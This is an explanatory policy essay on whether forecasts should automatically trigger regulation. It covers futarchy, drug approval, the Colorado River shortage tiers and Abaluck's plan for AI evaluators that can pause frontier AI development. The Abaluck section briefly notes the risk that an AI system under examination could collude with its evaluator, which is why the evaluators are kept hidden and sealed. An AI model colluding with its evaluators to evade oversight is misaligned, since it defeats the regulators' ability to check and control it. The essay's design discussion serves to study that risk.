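# Should Forecasting Systems Trigger Regulatory Decisions Automatically?

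## What would it mean for a forecast to decide, and who has proposed it?

Regulators often have to predict what will happen, such as whether a new drug will injure the people who take it or whether a bank is about to fail. Forecasting systems can help. The term covers statistical models, AI models, panels of human forecasters and prediction markets (where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities). Normally an official considers the forecast alongside other evidence and then decides. A few writers have proposed removing the official's decision, so that a forecast has legal effect as soon as it crosses a threshold set by law.

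In medicine, such a rule might allow a company to start testing a new drug in people once Model M, version 4, estimates that the chance of serious harm to any participant within 90 days is below 2%. The model and numbers are imaginary, but the rule has all the parts a real one would need.

Before anyone can forecast "serious harm," somebody has to specify which injuries count and whether the drug must have caused them.

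It also needs a named model and version. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), asked two commercial AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%. He reasonably found the agreement encouraging, but under a law with an 8% threshold, the two forecasts would have produced opposite legal results. The law therefore has to specify one system, or a formula for combining several, and what happens when the developer releases an update.

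The threshold is 2%. The legal effect in this example is a permission, but it could also be a ban or a duty to apply for a licence. The last element is an override, an official's power to set aside the result the forecast would produce, and the imaginary rule has none.

### Advice, default and trigger

A forecast can have more or less control over a decision. At the weak end, it is advice that an official considers but is free to ignore. Alexander's essay proposes nothing more binding than this. He imagines businesses asking an AI forecaster how much a new product line will earn and defence analysts putting its estimates in their slides, but he doubts that politicians will listen much.

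A presumptive default is stronger. The forecast's result stands unless an official overrides it within a set time, perhaps two weeks. An automatic trigger takes effect with no further official decision. In practice, the difference between the two depends on staffing. If an office with a presumptive default receives two hundred forecasts a week and has time to read only ten, the other hundred and ninety take effect automatically.

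A trigger can also work without a forecast. A rule that halts a trial after the second case of liver failure responds to something that has already happened. AI policy has well-known proposals of this type. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer stops certain work whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers hear of the result and pause related work too. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, lists six possible future capabilities that might deserve commitments in advance. Outsiders can check whether a model passed a test, which is a large advantage in a legal dispute, but the evidence may come late.

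The line between capability triggers and forecast triggers is a bit blurry, since whoever picks the capability to test for has already guessed that it leads to harm. But people make that guess once, when they write the rule, whereas a forecasting system produces a new estimate for every case, and that estimate determines what the law requires.

### Validation, calibration and two ways to be wrong

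Anyone giving a forecasting system such power will first want to validate it, which means testing it for the intended use on cases that were not used to build it. One thing to test is calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a thousand trials a 2% chance of serious harm, about twenty of them should cause serious harm.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecasting system useful. Around 12% of drug candidates win approval, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report of October 2026. A model that answered "12%" for every candidate would be very well calibrated but have no practical value, because it could not tell a good drug from a bad one. A useful system has to give different candidates different probabilities, and those probabilities have to match how often such candidates are approved.

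The same report shows how far current practice is from validation in this sense. BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen company that simulates trials on virtual patients, gave Reuters its predictions in July 2026 for several prominent drug trials whose results were still unknown. Five of six have been right so far. The company correctly predicted the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug for which Novartis had expected peak sales of $5 billion a year, but wrongly predicted that pelacarsen, another Novartis drug, would succeed. It was right to make the predictions beforehand, but coin flips would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, and predictions of success or failure without probabilities cannot show calibration.

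A forecaster's suitability for the intended use matters as much as its score. Alexander trusts AI forecasters on elections and wars in the coming year. When he asked them about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement is funding heavily, they gave it 1% and 2.2%. He remained hopeful because the question lay outside the range where such systems have been shown to work, and he admitted that this looked bad. He may well be right about the range. But someone who uses a forecast as advice can judge whether it applies after seeing the number, while the drafters of an automatic trigger have to judge this beforehand for every question the rule will cover.

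Even a well-validated system will make mistakes, and they come in two kinds. A wrongful permission lets through a trial or product that should have stopped. A wrongful refusal stops or delays one that should have gone ahead. Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each is. Let *p* be a calibrated probability of harm, *H* the loss from permitting a harmful trial, and *B* the loss from refusing a good one. Permitting then has an expected cost of *pH* and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. The two are equal when

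*p* = *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Setting a 2% threshold therefore means treating a harmful trial as 49 times as bad as losing a good one. That ratio depends on how much people care about each outcome, so a forecasting system can't supply it. Someone with the authority to speak for those people has to choose it.

### Hanson's futarchy

The most ambitious proposal in this field uses that division of labour, with people choosing the goals and a forecasting system judging how to reach them. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposes a form of government he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, starting from gross domestic product (GDP) and perhaps adding things like lifespan, leisure and the state of the environment. Speculators would then bet on which policies would raise this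 measure. A proposed policy would become law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise the measure.

The market produces this estimate through conditional bets. Welfare, *W*, is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In one market, people trade an asset that pays *W* dollars if the new policy, *N*, becomes law, and they pay for it with a fraction of an asset that pays one dollar if *N* becomes law. If *N* fails, both assets are worthless, so nobody gains or loses from the trade. Traders therefore need to consider only the futures in which *N* passes, and the price can serve as an estimate of E[*W* | *N*], the expected welfare given *N*. A parallel market on the status quo, *Q*, yields E[*W* | *Q*]. Prices of 0.62 for *N* and 0.58 for *Q* would mean that traders expect the new policy to improve welfare.

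Hanson also requires a valid proposal to name a short window in which the market can approve it, and to make clear what compliance involves and which older policies it replaces. The proposal may not violate constitutional rights. It also may not substantially change how the government measures welfare, since otherwise the easiest way to raise the score would be to change the measure.

Hanson also requires the market to favour the proposal "clearly", and he offers sample settings. Anyone could pay a $100,000 fee to make a proposal, and the government would refund ten times that amount on approval. The price difference would have to average at least twice the bid–ask spread (the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell) in both markets, in each of two consecutive weeks. He treats these numbers as adjustable. In BBC Focus (2009), he described a proposal being adopted one day after prices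 clearly favour it.

Hanson also requires a proposal to pass a second market, because the legislature may have defined welfare badly, leaving out something that people turn out to care about. This market estimates the policy's effect on welfare *as the legislature will define it* after a delay, such as a year. A trader who spots a flaw in today's definition can bet that representatives will fix it. If the second market clearly predicts a loss, the proposal is rejected. Otherwise it becomes law immediately. Courts may rule on whether a policy was valid and what its ambiguities mean, but no official can reject it for being unwise. Futarchy is therefore an automatic trigger in the terms used above, since only another forecast can veto a policy on its merits.

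Hanson also describes versions that cover less than a whole government. Lizka (2021), in *Summary and Takeaways*, a detailed reading of the paper, picks out one in which markets can only block bills. Legislators pass bills as they do now, but a bill fails if market prices clearly indicate that it would lower welfare. Hanson's example for a single agency is the central bank. The government writes a formula for good results, such as growth minus unemployment minus inflation in each of the next forty quarters, with a deduction for abrupt changes in policy. Each week there are three markets, for raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them alone. If "up" or "down" trades consistently above "same" for the week, rates move in that direction.

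Forty quarters is ten years. Traders could sell their holdings long before then, but anyone checking the market's prices against actual outcomes would have to wait a decade for the first complete case. Drug regulation would have a milder version of this problem wherever a drug's benefit takes years to appear. It would also need a narrower measure than national welfare, because no single drug is likely to change national welfare noticeably. Hanson discusses that difficulty for sports stadiums. He proposes that the market approve, once, a general policy of sending all stadium decisions to markets that use a more local measure.

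Hanson argues against the usual instinct that it is safer for a market to advise on a decision than to bind it. Traders might, for example, price a company's stock on the condition that the board keeps its chief executive. They know that the board has private information and that, if it keeps him, it has probably learned something good. The conditional price therefore goes up, and it may do so even when all the evidence the traders have supports firing him. Linch, a commenter on Lizka's post, saw the same effect in a private forecasting tournament on covid. The organisers asked whether severe lockdowns would reduce deaths, and a fair number of forecasters concluded that lockdowns would coincide with more deaths, because governments would impose them when the epidemic was getting worse.

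These people produced conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if someone takes a certain decision. Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead anyone who reads it as the effect of the decision. Hanson suggests either letting insiders trade, so that the price reflects what they know, or letting the market price directly control the decision within a short, definite window, so that the decision reveals nothing the traders didn't already know. This is a good argument against a half-hearted use of markets, though markets that control decisions have their own incentive problems. Lizka concludes that advisory markets waste some of the available information and that binding ones carry more risks, including thin trading and a welfare measure that misses what people want.

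Nobody can settle this from experience yet. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, Hanson calls the system "as yet untried", and on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he notes some interest from people who want to use it to govern blockchain organisations. He cites real successes for betting markets, such as orange juice futures improving on government weather forecasts and markets beating Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. But these markets decided nothing, and orange juice traders have no influence over the weather. The case for futarchy has to assume that markets would stay accurate when their forecasts determine decisions.

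### Abaluck's insider forecasts

Hanson concedes that betting market prices cannot directly show the chance of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on the bet. The economist Jason Abaluck is concerned with that sort of disaster. His paper *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026) proposes using forecasts from AI models, instead of bettors, to trigger regulation of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. He argues that these companies need outside regulation because they would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. He also thinks that tests of the capabilities AI systems have already achieved, like those on Karnofsky's list, may be poor proxies for danger, or may detect it only after a dangerous change in an ability that no one was measuring.

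The scheme would run as follows.

1. A government agency, or a contractor working for it, builds several forecasting models on top of frontier AI models of different origins. Abaluck calls them evaluators. The laboratories do not know which ones the agency uses, which makes it harder for an AI system under examination to collude with its examiner.
2. The evaluators have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier laboratory. They run in secure environments with no outbound network connection, and nothing leaves except the probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator.
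3. Each evaluator independently estimates the probability of specified disasters at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months, on the condition that current or planned research goes ahead.
4. A formula chosen beforehand turns the separate risks into one headline number, perhaps by taking the largest.
5. When the number crosses the threshold, frontier development pauses, and human auditors can make an extensive safety assessment.
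6. Work resumes only once the forecast probability of disaster, *given that work resumes*, has fallen for a fixed period.

The italicised condition is needed because the plain probability of an AI disaster should drop during a pause, when less is going on. A rule based on that probability would lift the pause almost as soon as it began. The evaluators therefore have to estimate what would happen if the laboratories started again.

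Abaluck wants the questions to be as precise as contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi, two commercial prediction markets. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 for general use through its programming interface before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is a biological incident that kills at least a million people, anywhere in the world, by June 1, 2029. Access to GPT-7 must have been a necessary or substantial cause. Causation would be hard to establish after a real incident, but a court or an auditor would at least know what they had to find.

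Abaluck also requires validation against human forecasters before the system goes live. Incidents that kill a million people are too rare to test forecasts on, so the evaluators would also forecast more common outcomes, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and security breaches that stop short of disaster. If their inside information lets them beat prediction markets and superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusual accuracy) on these questions, that is evidence in favour of relying on them. He judges that the best models still forecast less accurately than superforecasters given similar information, and wants human forecasts to supplement the automated ones until the models catch up.

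This is a sensible test, but it leaves a big gap. Reading a laboratory's internal schedule should help a great deal in predicting a release date, but it is much less clear that it helps in estimating the chance that a stranger builds a weapon. An evaluator could do well on every question about frequent events and still be wrong by a factor of ten about an event with a probability of one in a thousand, and nobody could detect the error from the evaluator's record for a very long time.

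Abaluck leaves the threshold open. He writes that regulators would have to act immediately if the risk of an extinction event within a year exceeded 10%, but he gives that as an example of a clearly unacceptable level and says that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. He calls finding the right number "an important topic for separate analysis", so the most contested part of the rule is missing. A 10% threshold might not be crossed until it was too late, and a 0.1% threshold might stop the industry for years.

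Abaluck is also not entirely clear about how automatic the trigger would be. In one place he describes a tripwire for regulatory oversight, and in another he would require laboratories to get authorisation for any training run or release above a given level of forecast risk, which leaves the decision to an official. The pause, with its built-in condition for resuming, comes closest to an automatic trigger, and he describes no power to override it. He acknowledges that his forecasts are conditional and not counterfactual, so they can indicate that action is needed but not which measure would reduce the risk. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, makes a milder, related proposal to set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks and, once those are crossed, give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest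 work.

### The argument from delay in medicine

Abaluck's trigger would stop an activity, whereas in medicine the pressure is mostly for a forecast that lets one start. The argument for this begins with a prediction by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, which the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes and endorses in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (September 2025). Ball expects AI to speed up drug development within a few years, with headlines about companies finding ten "computationally validated" drugs in a week, probably towards the last quarter of the decade. He predicts that Americans will not benefit, because the approval backlog at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will be at a record high. He expects the agency will eventually do something to clear the backlog that many people will consider reckless.

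Tabarrok also argues that randomised trials measure average effects, which matter less as medicine learns to treat patients individually. He compares this to a mechanic, who can fix a car without running a trial once he has found the fault. He thinks the FDA's insistence on such trials leads it to discard many drugs that could help someone. He also argues that waiting for trials can lead to deaths. Doctors began prescribing dexamethasone, an old and already approved steroid, within hours of the RECOVERY trial's finding that it helped some covid patients. He estimates that a million people would likely have died in the meantime if the drug had needed new FDA efficacy trials.

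All of this is about wrongful refusal, which is easy to overlook because its victims rarely know what they missed. In the dexamethasone case, though, doctors acted quickly on the result of a large randomised trial. The case supports only skipping a second round of permission once good evidence exists, and a model's forecast is not yet that evidence. Ball's passage and Tabarrok's post offer a motive for a forecast-based trigger, but neither proposes one.

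The backlog is still a prediction. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) noted in July that no drug discovered by AI had yet won FDA approval. Clinical development also takes much longer than FDA review at present. OpenAI, which sells AI and has no obvious reason to understate regulatory delay, puts the median clinical development of an innovative drug at 8.3 years and the FDA's review at 9.9 months, down from 26.6 months. On those figures, a trigger that eliminated the review would save less than a tenth of the combined time. The forecast would have to replace some of the trials to save much more.

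Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a pharmaceutical scientist who develops biological drugs, object at this point. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026), they consider a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug that is the first of its class and targets a mechanism no one has shown to alter the disease in humans. For such a drug, they write, "no algorithm's confidence can substitute for a real trial." The problem is validation, because trust in a model depends on how it performed on similar past cases, and a first-in-class drug has hardly any.

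They do not defend every trial, though. Biosimilars are near copies of existing biological medicines, and laboratory analysis can often compare copy and original in such detail that another efficacy study in patients adds little. Niazi has long argued for dropping those studies. Their general rule is that each demand for evidence should name the uncertainty it is supposed to resolve, and that regulators should accept a validated model wherever it can resolve that uncertainty. They would test such models against outcomes in real patients, never against other models alone. This suggests that if drug approval has room for a forecast trigger, biosimilars are the first place to look, though they are also the products where the least time is at stake scientifically.

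Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper, disputes the argument on different grounds. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Teslo distinguishes the chance that a trial succeeds from the time it takes to run. Better predictions raise the chance of success, but researchers may still have to recruit a thousand patients across ten hospitals and wait for a slow disease to progress.

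Her best example is osteoporosis. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, which predicts drug responses so well that 83.7% of final-stage (Phase III) trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, because high confidence in the drugs has not shortened the trials. Researchers still have to wait for enough participants to break bones, which requires 10,000 to 16,000 people over three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

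A supporter of automatic approval would answer that this is a reason to let the forecast replace the trial. But by the same figures, if regulators had approved every osteoporosis drug when it entered Phase III, about one in six approvals would have gone to a drug that later failed. At the average rate for all diseases, more than two in five would have. A forecasting model would have to identify those failures in advance, far better than the best animal model now does. Teslo adds that the models need data from human trials to improve, so a rule that eliminated trials would also deprive them of that data.

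Teslo still holds regulators partly responsible for the delay. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* (April 2026) reports FDA Commissioner Marty Makary's estimate that paperwork takes up roughly 45% of the time between the first trial phase and the application for approval. For small early trials, Teslo recommends the Australian system, in which an ethics committee reviews the study and the sponsor only has to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or halt the trial. Industry leaders told her informally that sites there start giving patients the drug about twice as fast as in the United States. This evidence is weak, but the mechanism is clear. The trial goes ahead by default, without any forecasting system, and officials step in when they see a reason to.

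## Which official decisions already follow automatically from a model's forecast?

Outside medicine, forecasts already control some official decisions. Governments use models to help set fishing quotas, restrict activity during Delhi's smog season and release disaster aid. Under guidelines that run through 2026, a computer projection made each August determines how much Colorado River water Arizona and Nevada can use the following year. This rule is an especially clear example because its text is public, a new forecast is published every month, and it has been in use long enough to see where it went wrong.

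### How the forecast sets the water supply

The river feeds two large reservoirs. Water released from Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, flows down to Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam. The Lower Basin states of California, Arizona and Nevada depend on Lake Mead. In a normal year they may use up to 7.5 million acre-feet in total: 4.4 million for California, 2.8 million for Arizona and 0.3 million for Nevada. An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre one foot deep, or about 1,230 cubic metres.

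By law, the US Secretary of the Interior decides whether the lower Colorado River has enough water for all its users. Before 2007 no Secretary had declared a shortage, and users could not tell how far Lake Mead would have to fall before the Secretary declared one, or how much water they would lose. This uncertainty became urgent as the river's reservoirs dropped from 94% full in 1999 to 54% in 2007. The Interior Department's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007) replaced the Secretary's judgement with a schedule of cuts for different lake levels. Greater predictability was one of its main purposes.

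The schedule depends on the projected height of Lake Mead's surface above sea level on the coming January 1. The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior agency that runs the dams, publishes this projection in a monthly report called the 24-Month Study, and the schedule uses the August edition. If the projection is at or below 1,075 feet, Arizona and Nevada together lose 333,000 acre-feet. They lose 417,000 if it is below 1,050 feet and 500,000 if it is below 1,025.

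Those cuts turned out to be too small. In 2019 the states agreed to a drought plan that added contributions, which begin at a higher lake level and eventually include California. *Lower Basin Drought Contingency Operations* (2021) gives the combined amounts below, in thousands of acre-feet. Mexico takes separate cuts under its treaty with the United States.

| Projected level of Lake Mead on January 1 (feet) | Arizona | Nevada | California | Total |
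|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,075, up to 1,090 | 192 | 8 | 0 | 200 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 512 | 21 | 0 | 533 |
| Above 1,045, below 1,050 | 592 | 25 | 0 | 617 |
| Above 1,040, up to 1,045 | 640 | 27 | 200 | 867 |
| Above 1,035, up to 1,040 | 640 | 27 | 250 | 917 |
| Above 1,030, up to 1,035 | 640 | 27 | 300 | 967 |
| 1,025 to 1,030 | 640 | 27 | 350 | 1,017 |
| Below 1,025 | 720 | 30 | 350 | 1,100 |

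The cuts increase in uneven steps. When the projected lake level drops from 1,045.01 feet to 1,045.00, the total cut grows by 250,000 acre-feet, which is most of what Nevada may use in a year. No hydrologist could forecast the level four months ahead precisely enough to distinguish the two. Any rule with a sharp threshold has this problem, and it is worse when a lot changes at the threshold. A sliding scale would have avoided it but would have been more complicated to negotiate.

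### What the model does

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Reclamation's 24-Month Study Lake Powell Projections* (Wang, Udall and colleagues, 2022) explains how Reclamation produces its projections. For the next few months, a federal forecasting centre puts current snowpack and soil moisture into a model of how water runs off the land. It runs the model many times with temperatures and rainfall from past years, which gives a range of possible flows into Lake Powell. For later months, when current snowpack doesn't help predict flows, Reclamation uses statistics on river flow over a 30-year reference period. A second model then simulates twelve reservoirs, including how much water each dam will release under the existing rules.

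The Bureau of Reclamation produces dry, middle and wet versions of its forecast. Inflow should exceed the level assumed in the dry version nine times out of ten, and the level assumed in the wet version one time in ten. The shortage schedule uses only the middle version, called "Most Probable," which assumes the median inflow.

The rule sets its threshold as a lake level and states no probability, but it implies one. If the middle projection is exactly 1,075 feet, the chance that the lake ends up lower is roughly 50%. By the formula for setting thresholds, the rule in effect counts an unnecessary cut as just as bad as a missed one. Using the dry projection would have started the cuts earlier and counted a missed cut as about nine times as bad as an unnecessary one. Either choice could be defended, but the words "Most Probable" make the choice easy to overlook.

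The amount of water released from Lake Powell depends on the projected levels of both lakes, and a large autumn release in turn raises Lake Mead before January 1. When Reclamation expects to release more than 8.23 million acre-feet from Lake Powell to balance the two lakes, the guidelines require it to recalculate Lake Mead's projected level with the extra autumn water included. Engineers can do this because they know how much water they plan to release and roughly how far it will raise the lake. The recalculation would be much harder if the decision worked by changing how people behave.

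The 2007 guidelines refer to the August 24-Month Study but do not specify a version of the model. When Reclamation moved its reference period from 1981–2010 to 1991–2020 in the autumn of 2021, the new projections had the same legal force as the old ones. This is convenient because an outdated model in a statute would be hard to remove, but it also means that the agency's technical staff can change who gets water without anyone amending the rule.

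### How much the Secretary can still change

The Secretary formally determines whether there is a shortage in each year's operating plan, after consulting the states, so the trigger is not strictly automatic. But in an ordinary year the Secretary has nothing left to decide, because under the text the Secretary "shall" use the August projection, and the amount of water for each tier is fixed.

The exception is for "extraordinary circumstances." The guidelines list dam safety, public health and other emergencies, as well as unforeseen developments "arising from actual operating experience," a phrase that could cover a great deal. The arrangement is closest to a presumptive default, although the Secretary has no deadline for acting.

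Any of the seven states in the river basin can also demand a mid-year review. For Lake Mead, the Secretary can use this review to deliver more water than the August forecast allowed, but not less. The states may therefore get some water back within months if the forecast was too low. If it was too high, they keep taking the larger amount until the next year, unless the Secretary invokes extraordinary circumstances.

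The drought plan has a smaller correction that also favours water users. States can meet part of their contributions with water they previously saved in Lake Mead, which then becomes a restricted kind of credit. If the lake is higher on January 1 than forecast, any credit that would not have been restricted at the true level returns to its original type. The drafters evidently expected forecast errors and worried more about taking too much water from users than about leaving too little in the lake, which is understandable because the users were negotiating the plan.

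### The first shortage, and an adjusted lake level

The schedule first led to a shortage declaration on August 16, 2021. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation announces 2022 operating conditions for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2021) gave a projected level for Lake Mead of 1,065.85 feet, about nine feet below the threshold. The shortage cut Arizona's supply by 512,000 acre-feet, or 18% of its annual share, Nevada's by 21,000, or 7%, and Mexico's by 80,000. The cuts for Arizona and Nevada match the table exactly.

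The best evidence for the system is that the size of each state's cut was already settled when officials declared the lower river's first shortage, in the middle of a drought. Officials also had little warning from the snow, because snowfall the previous winter had been near average, yet spring runoff into Lake Powell was only 26% of average.

The next year, Lake Powell was getting close to the level at which its dam can no longer generate electricity, so Interior decided to release 7 million acre-feet from it instead of the planned 7.48 million. Holding back the other 480,000 acre-feet made Lake Mead lower than it would otherwise have been. The Bureau of Reclamation (2022) said the decision would not affect future tiers, and that it would account for the water "as if" it had reached Lake Mead.

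In August 2022, the Interior Department (2022) projected that Lake Mead would stand at 1,040.78 feet at the end of the year. It then added 480,000 acre-feet that the lake would not actually hold, which raised the figure to 1,047.61 feet, and used the higher figure to set the shortage tier that determines each state's cuts. Arizona lost 592,000 acre-feet, Nevada 25,000 and California nothing. Under the unadjusted projection, the schedule would have taken 640,000 from Arizona, 27,000 from Nevada and 200,000 from California. The adjustment therefore left the three states with 250,000 acre-feet more to use.

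Interior called this "operational neutrality," and there is a fair argument for it. The water still existed and would have been in Lake Mead if the federal government had not held it upstream. Cutting the states' supply further because of a federal decision to protect a federal dam would have looked unfair. Reclamation's spokesperson, Patti Aaron, had also explained the method to CNN (2022) before the August result, when she expected that using the actual level would almost certainly move the Lower Basin from the first shortage tier to the second. By August the lake had fallen so far that the second tier applied either way, and the adjustment mainly affected whether California had to contribute.

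The thresholds are there to keep water in Lake Mead, but the 480,000 acre-feet Interior added to the calculation was not in the lake. Interior changed neither the model nor the thresholds, and it presented the addition as part of the calculation, yet the effect was as large as that of many overrides. A forecast-based rule for medicine would likely lead to the same kind of dispute. If a model's estimate of serious harm was slightly above the limit, a company would have a strong reason to argue, perhaps correctly, that two of the injuries in the data came from a contaminated batch and shouldn't count. The rule would need to name who settles such questions, and preferably require them to do so before they see which side of the threshold the forecast falls on.

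### How accurate the forecasts were

Wang and colleagues compared the August projections from 2010 to 2021 with Lake Powell's actual levels. The middle projection tended to overestimate the lake's level at the end of the year, by as much as about 10 feet. The September projections came within about 5 feet. April projections of the level at the end of September missed by as much as 20 feet in either direction, and May projections by about 10. The researchers concluded that September would be better than August for setting Lake Powell's tier, and that May would be better than April for adjusting it.

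These results are for Lake Powell, and the errors at Lake Mead may have been quite different, because its inflow comes mostly from a dam that Reclamation controls. Still, some of the bands in the table above are only five feet wide, so even a modest error at Lake Mead could put the states in the wrong band.

The government ties so much to the August number, even though a better one arrives a month later, probably because cities and farmers need time to prepare for a cut. Legal deadlines often force this tradeoff between accuracy and notice. Drug regulation would face it too, since a model with another six months of data would usually forecast better.

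The forecasts are much less accurate further ahead. Kuhn and Schmidt (2025), in *Awaiting the Colorado River 24-Month Study*, reviewed a middle projection from the summer of 2024 that put Lake Powell at 3,593 feet a year later, with 10.36 million acre-feet in storage. The lake was 38 feet lower and held 7.46 million acre-feet. This forecast did not set a tier, because the tiers depend on forecasts only a few months ahead, so its error is not direct evidence against them. But it shows how quickly the model would become unfit for setting tiers if the rule used a longer horizon.

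The cause of this bias is fairly well understood. For the second year of each forecast, Reclamation assumes that river flow will resemble the reference period. Median flow in the earlier reference period, 1981–2010, was 9% higher than flow since the current drought began around 2000. The newer reference period is drier but still wetter than the drought years, so Wang and colleagues expected the bias to shrink but not disappear. In some years the second-year forecasts overestimated the flow into Lake Powell by about 7 million acre-feet, almost as much as the Lower Basin uses in a normal year.

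Reclamation's forecasters followed an international convention for choosing the reference period, which would have been sensible for most of the twentieth century. But the climate was changing, and a model validated on past decades kept forecasting more water than arrived. Forecasts that are too high lead to cuts that are too small, and the mid-year review had no power to make the cuts larger.

### When a correct forecast is not enough

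The cuts in the 2007 schedule were too small to work even with perfect forecasts. In its review of the guidelines, the Bureau of Reclamation (2021) found that objective criteria had improved its management of the river but that drought had made the 2019 plan necessary. A year later, that plan was not enough either. In August 2022, Interior estimated that stabilising the two lakes would take between 600,000 and 4.2 million acre-feet of additional water or conservation every year until 2026, compared with the 1.1 million acre-feet cut under the schedule's most severe tier.

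So when Interior announced the automatic cuts, it also had to ask for voluntary conservation, offer money for it, and prepare new powers to reduce releases from the dams. Within two years of the first shortage, it also invoked the extraordinary-circumstances clause, which the drafters had reserved for emergencies, to limit how much water Lake Powell would release in 2023.

Checking only whether the model is accurate can easily miss a failure in the rule that turns its forecast into a decision. In 2007, negotiators chose a cut of 500,000 acre-feet for a Lake Mead level of 1,025 feet, partly because seven states could agree on it. The forecast could only determine which of the negotiators' written options applied.

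Under the guidelines, whenever Lake Mead is below 1,025 feet, the Secretary must consult the states each year about whether it is likely to fall below 1,000 feet and, if so, discuss further measures. The schedule contains no automatic cut for that situation. A formula determines the response in moderately bad years and people decide what to do in the worst ones, which is nearly the reverse of Abaluck's proposal for AI. The Colorado arrangement makes more sense to the extent that extreme cases have the fewest precedents for validating a model, but officials may respond slowly.

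### What replaces the 2007 guidelines

The drafters made the 2007 rule temporary so that the government could gain experience with it. It covers decisions made through 2025 for operations through 2026. By the time a replacement was due, the seven states had not reached a long-term agreement, the winter snowpack had been the lowest on record, and the two lakes together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

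On August 21, 2026, the Interior Department (2026) announced a ten-year framework and detailed rules for its first two years. The department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) replace Lake Mead's forecast tiers with a fixed cut of 1.25 million acre-feet to the Lower Basin in both 2027 and 2028. Under the states' proposed agreement, Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. If the states don't complete it, the Interior Secretary will divide the water according to existing law.

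The fixed cut is larger than any in the old schedule, and it applies whatever the August study projects. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) has already used it for 2027. Forecasts for Lake Mead now mostly lead to consultation. If the middle projection shows the lake falling below 1,010 feet at any point in the next twelve months, the Secretary must consult the states, the tribes and others about what to do. A likely rise to 1,125 feet would lead to talks about giving the states more water.

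Interior cites the dangerously low reservoirs and the lack of consensus as reasons for the change. It doesn't describe the change as a rejection of forecasting, and it says the two-year rules set no precedent. A forecast that determines whether to make cuts is also less useful once everyone expects them. Still, the government had used a forecast-based schedule for shortages for almost twenty years, and it chose a negotiated number instead when the situation became severe.

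The new guidelines make forecasts more important in managing Lake Powell. They aim to keep the lake above 3,510 feet, a safe margin above 3,490 feet, where water can no longer reach the turbines. Each August, the projected lake level for October 1 places the coming year in one of three ranges. In the middle range, from 3,540 to 3,565 feet, Reclamation first simulates an annual release of 8 million acre-feet. If the simulated lake stays at or above 3,510 feet throughout, that becomes the initial release. If not, Reclamation tries 7.5 million and then 7 million. From October to April, it reruns the forecast every month and can lower the release to 6 million.

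For Lake Powell elevations below 3,540 feet, the Bureau of Reclamation simulates a release of 7 million acre-feet. If that release would take the lake under 3,510 feet, Reclamation postpones the decision until April, when it knows how much snow has fallen. In the meantime, it publishes two official projections, one for a release of 6 million acre-feet and one for 7 million. This situation applies now, so the release for the water year that began on October 1, 2026, is still undecided but will be between those amounts.

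This design has several advantages over a single August number. Reclamation considers what would happen under each possible decision, uses new information as it comes in, and can wait when waiting is worth more than an early answer. But the design is somewhat less predictable, and predictability was one of the main reasons for having a schedule. If a forecast has the lake falling below 3,500 feet, the rule again requires the Secretary to consult and consider further action instead of setting an automatic response.

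### How much of this carries over to drugs

The Colorado rule had unusually good conditions for an automatic trigger. Reclamation forecasts the levels of the same two lakes every month, so it has a long record of predicting the exact quantity the law uses. The August projection can be checked on January 1, less than five months later, and nobody disputes the result because anyone can read the gauge.

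Forecasts are much harder to check in drug approval than in hydrology. Regulators see many applications, but each concerns a different molecule, and results can take years. It is also far more contentious whether a drug caused a patient's heart attack than how high a lake is. Hydrologists learn every year whether their forecast was right, whichever tier applied. If a drug trial is blocked because of a model's forecast, nobody finds out whether the trial would have hurt anyone. Giving a forecasting system the power to block trials would therefore gradually reduce the evidence available to check its decisions.

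The consequences of a mistake also differ. A mistaken tier deprives a state of a few percent of its water, and the mid-year review can return some of it. The states that bear the cuts also helped negotiate the schedule. Drug approval is closer to all or nothing, a later correction can't undo a patient's liver failure, and the people who would take the drug had no part in negotiating the rules.

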